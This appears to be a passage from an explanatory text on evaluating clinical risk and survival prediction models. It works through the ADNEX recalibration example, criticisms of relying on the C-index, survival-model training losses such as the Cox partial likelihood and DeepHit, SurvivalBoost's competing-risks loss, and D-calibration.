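The guidance illustrates its measures with ADNEX, the model for ovarian tumours described earlier. Of the 894 women in the test data, 434 had a malignant tumour. Surgeons can use the predicted risk to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. Using that threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable.

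The model ranked tumours well but underestimated the risk of cancer across almost the whole range. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it with a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk.

| Measure | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log score, total for all women | 370 | 337 |
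| Sensitivity at 10% | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity at 10% | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 score at 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration improved the strictly proper scores. It did not change the order of the predictions, so the AUC stayed the same. But six of the seven classification measures got worse, including accuracy and the F1 score. A researcher who relied on accuracy would have wrongly concluded that recalibration had damaged the model.

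Recalibration raised the predicted risks, so more women crossed the 10% threshold. The model now identified 427 of the 434 cancers, up from 414, but it also selected about 269 women with benign tumours for advanced surgery, up from 164. Accuracy fell because it weights missed cancers and unnecessary operations equally, so 13 extra cancers found and 105 extra unnecessary operations are a net loss of 92 correct classifications. At a 10% threshold, nine unnecessary operations count as much as one missed cancer, so the change is worth 13 − 105/9, or slightly more than one extra cancer found. Net benefit therefore rose by only about 0.001.

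Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated and retested the model on the same 894 women, so the results after recalibration are somewhat optimistic. The log score could not have got worse, because they fitted the correction by minimising it. The case is good evidence about how the measures behave, but researchers would have to test the recalibrated model on other patients to find out how well it works.

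The small change in net benefit also shows that a clear improvement in calibration may hardly matter for a particular decision. At the 10% threshold, advanced surgery for every woman would have had a net benefit of 0.428, slightly below the model's 0.443 before recalibration. The recalibrated risk would still be more useful to a woman who wants to know how likely she is to have cancer.

### Effects on patients

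Good results on all these measures don't guarantee that a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients even if it discriminates well or is well calibrated after doctors start using it. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die soon whatever their treatment, and doctors stop treating them. If those patients then die from lack of treatment, the predictions will look accurate. A validation study therefore can't replace a trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the model. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend such a trial, where possible, before doctors rely on a model for treatment decisions.

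## How survival models are trained and compared in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually test a new survival model by training it and several others on the same datasets and reporting which scores best. The result depends on the measure they use to compare the models and on the training loss, the quantity that each model's parameters are adjusted to minimise. If neither rewards correct probabilities, the best-scoring model may predict the wrong risks.

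### How often researchers rely on the C-index

Lillelund and colleagues argue in their position paper "Stop Chasing the C-index" that many of these comparisons use the wrong measure. Of the 92 papers they reviewed from 2023 to 2025, 62 used Harrell's C-index, 26 used a Brier score weighted for censoring, and nine used D-calibration, a test of whole survival curves explained below. They judged that about 72% of the papers used measures that did not fully fit the stated aim or the assumptions about censoring. This includes papers that partly met the criteria. Their search favoured machine-learning and biomedical venues over biostatistics.

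One of their examples is MOTOR, a large model built from 55 million patient records to predict when a diagnosis will occur. Its developers reported the Brier score, a calibration test and two versions of the C-index, but not how far the predicted times were from the actual ones. Another is HACSurv, a model designed for dependent censoring. Its developers tested it with a Brier score whose weights assume independent censoring.

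Lillelund and colleagues also fitted Cox models to simulated data and scored them against the true event times, which a real study would not have. When censoring was unrelated to both the event times and the predictors, the C-index was 0.634 and the integrated Brier score was 0.090. Under strongly dependent censoring, the C-index was only slightly lower, at 0.609, but the integrated Brier score was 0.245, almost as bad as the 0.25 from forecasting 50% at every time. When they calculated the scores from the censored data instead, both measures became increasingly biased and could improve while the model was getting worse.

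Defenders of the C-index reply that it often improves together with other measures, that a familiar measure makes new results comparable with old ones, and that any bias from censoring affects all models on a dataset alike. Lillelund and colleagues answer that the bias can differ between models that make different assumptions about censoring. That is correct in principle, but there is less evidence from real models. *The C-index illusion* re-examined three published models, which predict hard-drive failures, loan defaults and when users leave online communities. None of the original papers reported a calibration measure or a proper score, but the re-examination's direct test for reversed rankings was not significant.

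The position paper's main advice is to choose measures based on how people will use the predictions. If users need a ranking, researchers should report the C-index or an AUC. If users need a predicted time, the average error in that time is more suitable, and if they will act on probabilities, researchers should measure calibration. Papers that propose a general-purpose method should report at least one measure of each kind. The advice on probabilities is incomplete because a model can be well calibrated without using any predictors. Researchers therefore also need a strictly proper score.

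### When a ranking is enough

*Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of doctors who have a single donor liver and want to give it to the patient who would otherwise die first. The doctors need to know which patient is at greatest risk, but not how great that risk is.

The same applies when a programme has a fixed number of places. In the population with true risks of 10% and 40%, a clinic with 1,000 places for 2,000 people would choose the higher-risk half whether it used the true risks or the halved ones. If it instead treated everyone with a risk above 25%, it would choose the same people using the true risks but nobody using the halved ones.

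Even when a programme has a fixed number of places, the C-index may not be the best measure of ranking. If the places are for people likely to have the event within five years, the AUC at five years is safer, because the C-index can score a wrong ranking higher than the right one when hazards cross. Both measures also average over all pairs, whereas a programme with 100 places for 1,000 people only needs to get the right people into the top 100. Counting how many of the events occur among those 100 would measure this more directly. The people at highest risk are also not always the ones who would benefit most from treatment.

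### The Cox partial likelihood

Many neural networks for survival data use the training loss of the Cox model. The model gives each person a score f and multiplies a shared baseline hazard by e^f. Whenever someone has the event, the loss is

−log(that person's e^f ÷ sum of e^f over everyone still under observation)

The Cox partial likelihood, written as a loss, uses the order of the events but not the times between them. Adding the same number to everyone's score does not change the loss, so it cannot determine anyone's absolute risk. To get absolute risks, researchers usually estimate the baseline hazard afterwards with the Breslow method. At each event, this method adds 1 divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of everyone still at risk to the cumulative baseline hazard.

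Suppose patient A dies first, patient B dies second and patient C survives. One model gives them hazard multipliers of 4, 2 and 1, and another gives them 16, 4 and 1. Both models rank the patients perfectly, so both have a C-index of 1. The cumulative baseline hazard by the second death is 1/7 + 1/3 = 0.476 under the first model and 1/21 + 1/5 = 0.248 under the second. The models therefore predict different risks of death by then, such as 38% and 22% for patient C.

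| Patient | Risk with multipliers 4, 2, 1 | Risk with multipliers 16, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 98% |
| B | 61% | 63% |
| C | 38% | 22% |

In both cases, the Breslow method makes the expected number of deaths during follow-up equal two, the number observed. It corrects the overall level of risk but not predictions that are too spread out or too bunched together.

The partial likelihood loss depends on the spread of the multipliers. Its total falls from 0.97 for the first set to 0.50 for the second, because the patients died in exactly the predicted order. With more patients, some would die out of order, and exaggerated multipliers would raise the loss. This sensitivity to spread may explain why sources classify the loss differently. Lillelund and colleagues call it a ranking loss, while *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls it a strictly proper scoring rule.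 Neither description is quite right, because the loss depends on the sizes of the differences between scores but does not determine the whole survival distribution.

### DeepHit's ranking term

DeepHit, published in 2018, divides time into intervals and predicts the probability of an event in each. Its training loss has two parts. One is a version of the censored log score for intervals. The other is a ranking term, which its developers added to improve discrimination. For each pair in which person i has the event at time t and person j has not yet had it, the ranking term adds

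exp(−(F̂ᵢ(t) − F̂ⱼ(t))/σ)

where F̂(t) is the predicted probability of an event by time t and σ is a constant. This becomes smaller as the gap between the two predictions grows, even if the gap is already larger than the true one.

The ranking term can make a strictly proper loss improper. A simplified version with one horizon and σ = 1 adds the average of the ranking term over all pairs to the ordinary log score. In the population with true risks of 10% and 40%, predictions of about 7% and 50% minimise the total. The AUC is still 0.70, so a researcher who looked only at discrimination would not notice the error.

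In *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* (2019), DeepHit generally had the best concordance but the worst integrated Brier score on three of four datasets. Its ranking term may not be the only cause of the poor Brier scores. In *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024), Qi, Yu and Greiner agree that the term may improve discrimination but worsen calibration, but also found that DeepHit predicted that everyone would die by its last time point. This would happen without the ranking term too, because DeepHit's probabilities add up to 1 over its time intervals. The resulting error is largest when many people are still alive at the end of follow-up.

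### Training on the censored log score

Researchers can avoid this distortion by training on the censored log score alone, which is strictly proper over the follow-up period and does not require a censoring model. Yanagisawa notes that forecasters in other fields normally use a strictly proper score for both training and evaluation, while many neural survival models use custom losses that nobody has proved proper.

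Training with the censored log score is difficult because it requires both the predicted survival probability and the density. A network that predicts the density would have to integrate it over time to get the survival probability, for every person at every training step. SuMo-net instead predicts the survival probability directly, and restricts the weights that act on time so that predicted survival never rises over time. Differentiating the network's output then gives the density exactly. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* reports that SuMo-net makes predictions 20 to 100 times faster than earlier leading neural methods.

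### What happens to calibration in experiments

Comparisons of published models can't isolate the effect of a loss, because the models also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues used one network for each type of data and changed only the loss, across 18 datasets of clinical records, scans and tissue images. Their own loss is a smooth version of 1 minus the C-index, so it rewards only ranking. They converted the resulting scores into survival curves with the Breslow method.

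The table gives averages across ten datasets of clinical and genetic measurements and results for one set of brain scans from 499 patients with glioma. The discrete-time likelihood is a log score for time intervals. The last row adds a likelihood to the pure ranking loss.

| Training loss | C-index, ten datasets | Integrated Brier score, ten datasets | C-index, glioma | Integrated Brier score, glioma |
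|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure ranking | 0.785 | 0.131 | 0.691 | 0.160 |
| Cox partial likelihood | 0.781 | 0.130 | 0.683 | 0.160 |
| Discrete-time likelihood | 0.781 | 0.120 | 0.707 | 0.167 |
| DeepHit | 0.760 | 0.160 | 0.681 | 0.176 |
| Ranking plus likelihood | 0.780 | 0.274 | 0.708 | 0.168 |

The best loss in the table depends on the measure. On the ten datasets, the pure ranking loss has the highest C-index and the discrete-time likelihood has the lowest Brier score. On the glioma scans, the combined loss has the highest C-index but a worse Brier score than the Cox and pure ranking losses. The differences in C-index are mostly no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

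Training on the ranking loss alone did not noticeably worsen the Brier score compared with the Cox loss. This is evidence against the idea that a ranking loss always ruins calibration, but Chen and colleagues go too far in treating the integrated Brier score as a measure of calibration, because it also rewards discrimination. The combined loss scored much worse on the ten datasets, worse than a constant forecast of 50% would. This is surprising, since the likelihood should pull predictions towards the true risks. Differences in how the survival curves were calculated could partly explain the result.

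The choice of stopping point may also have favoured the ranking loss. Chen and colleagues saved each model repeatedly during training and kept the version with the best C-index on separate validation data. With the Cox loss and DeepHit, the validation loss started to rise while the C-index stayed level. The networks still ranked people equally well, but their predictions were becoming too extreme. Keeping the versions with the lowest validation loss might have given the likelihood-based models better Brier scores.

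Chen and colleagues see this rise as a drawback because the loss can't be relied on to choose the version with the best C-index. Choosing by the loss reduced DeepHit's C-index by as much as 0.08 on one dataset. With their ranking loss, the reduction never exceeded 0.011. But for anyone who needs correct risks, the rising loss is a useful warning sign that the C-index does not provide.

### A strictly proper loss for competing risks

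Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024), in *Survival Models*, developed a loss for situations in which one of several events can happen first. For a chosen horizon h, the model predicts the probability F̂ₖ(h) that each event k happens by then and before the others, and the probability Ŝ(h) that none of them does. These probabilities add up to 1. Each person's loss is

- −log F̂ₖ(h) / G(u) if event k happened at time u, no later than h
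- −log Ŝ(h) / G(h) if they were event-free at h
- 0 if follow-up ended before h without an event.

G is the probability of still being under observation, given the person's predictors. In the earlier example of 100 women, 20 died of other causes in year one and 20 of the remaining 80 had a recurrence in year two. If follow-up ends after year one for a random half of those 80, the study records 20 deaths with a weight of 1, 10 recurrences with a weight of 2 and 30 event-free women with a weight of 2. The weighted totals are 20, 20 and 60, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. Alberge and colleagues prove that the loss is strictly proper at each horizon if censoring is independent given the predictors and the weights are correct.

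Each person's loss depends only on their own record and prediction, so a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss and its gradient. The Cox loss lacks this property because it compares each person who has an event with everyone else still under observation. In a batch of one, that person's e^f is divided by itself, so the loss is zero whatever the model predicts.

The new loss also doesn't require a density, so it works with decision trees, whose predictions change in jumps. Alberge and colleagues used it in SurvivalBoost, which adds small trees one after another, each correcting some of the remaining error. Training repeats these steps:

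1. Draw a random horizon for each person and include it as a predictor.
2. Find the person's outcome at that horizon and calculate the weight from a model of censoring.
3. Add a tree that reduces the weighted loss.
4. After several rounds, update the censoring model using the current survival predictions.

One test of SurvivalBoost used records of about 470,000 breast cancer patients, with three kinds of competing event and 63% of patients censored. SurvivalBoost had the best integrated Brier score and the shortest training time among the models compared. The weights in that score came from a single Kaplan–Meier curve, so the comparison relied on a stronger assumption about censoring than SurvivalBoost's training loss does.

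They also compared models on three datasets with one type of event. The table shows some of the results for SUPPORT, a study of more than 8,000 hospital patients, and for one million customers from the KKBox subscription data. The log score approximates the censored log score on a time grid. A dash means the model ran out of memory.

| Model | Integrated Brier score, SUPPORT | Log score, SUPPORT | Integrated Brier score, KKBox | Log score, KKBox |
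|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.208 | 1.617 | 0.213 | 1.723 |
| DeepHit | 0.207 | 1.771 | 0.147 | 1.609 |
| DQS | 0.202 | 2.764 | 0.119 | 3.791 |
| SuMo-net | 0.194 | 1.818 | – | – |
| Random survival forest | 0.182 | 1.942 | – | – |
| SurvivalBoost | 0.181 | 1.560 | 0.105 | 1.183 |

SurvivalBoost had the best score on both measures in these two datasets. On the smaller METABRIC dataset, with about 2,000 breast cancer patients, the random survival forest scored slightly better on both, with a Brier score of 0.165 compared with 0.168. These differences were small compared with the variation between test sets.

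The ranking of the other models depends heavily on the score. DQS, Yanagisawa's network, had a much better Brier score than the Kaplan–Meier curve on the KKBox data, but its log score was more than twice as bad. A model can predict the risk at each horizon fairly well and still have a poor log score, as the random survival forest did in the earlier simulation. Even SuMo-net, which trains on the exact censored log score, did worse than Kaplan–Meier on the approximate version in SUPPORT. *Survival Regression* describes SuMo-net as suitable for several million observations, yet it ran out of memory here with one million, so the results may also depend on each model's implementation.

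Kvamme and Borgan found that weighted Brier scores on the KKBox data could favour models that had learned when follow-up would end. SurvivalBoost's Brier score lead of 0.002 over the next-best model on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that its predicted risks are more accurate.

### D-calibration

Haider and colleagues introduced D-calibration, short for distribution calibration, to test the whole survival curve rather than calibration at one horizon. If the predicted curves are correct, a tenth of people should have the event while their predicted survival is between 100% and 90%, another tenth while it is between 90% and 80%, and so on. In symbols, Ŝ(T | x) should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, where T is the person's event time and x their predictor values.

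To test this, researchers find each person's predicted survival probability at the time of their event, sort these values into ten equal intervals and count the people in each. A chi-squared test then checks whether the counts differ by more than chance would explain. By convention, a model passes if the p-value is at least 0.05.

A censored person has no known event time, so the method divides them among the intervals of predicted survival that are still possible. Suppose a patient's predicted survival was 25% when follow-up ended. If the curve is correct, their predicted survival at the time of the event is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 25%. The patient therefore counts as 0.2 of a person in the 20% to 30% interval and 0.4 in each of the two intervals below it.

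Someone censored at the start adds 0.1 to the count in every interval, whatever the model predicts. If there are many such people, the counts look equal even when the predictions for everyone else are poor. Haider and colleagues recognise this weakness, and it may have affected their results. They tested six models on eight medical datasets. In the two datasets with more than 80% of patients censored, every model passed. In the largest dataset, which had 2,402 cancer patients and 37% censored, only two models passed.

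One of those two was the Kaplan–Meier curve. It passed the D-calibration test on all eight datasets with a p-value of 1.000, because about a tenth of the population necessarily has the event during each 10% drop in the curve. But its C-index is always 0.5, because it gives everyone the same prediction. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a model separates people at higher and lower risk.

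D-calibration also does not guarantee calibration at a particular horizon. Haider and colleagues give an example with two groups of four patients, where the model predicts 75% survival to that horizon in one group and 25% in the other. Two patients in each group survive to the horizon, so both predictions are wrong. But of the eight patients, four die when their predicted survival is above 50% and four when it is below, so the model is perfectly D-calibrated when the test uses two intervals.

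A failed calibration test doesn't measure the size of the error. In *The C-index illusion*, the hard-drive model failed D-calibration on the data used to fit it, although its developers had reported a C-index of 0.958. Observed risk exceeded the average prediction by 1.2 percentage points at one year, 1.3 at two and 2.1 at three. Neither the p-value nor the C-index shows whether errors of that size matter, which depends on how common failures are and what the owner would do differently.
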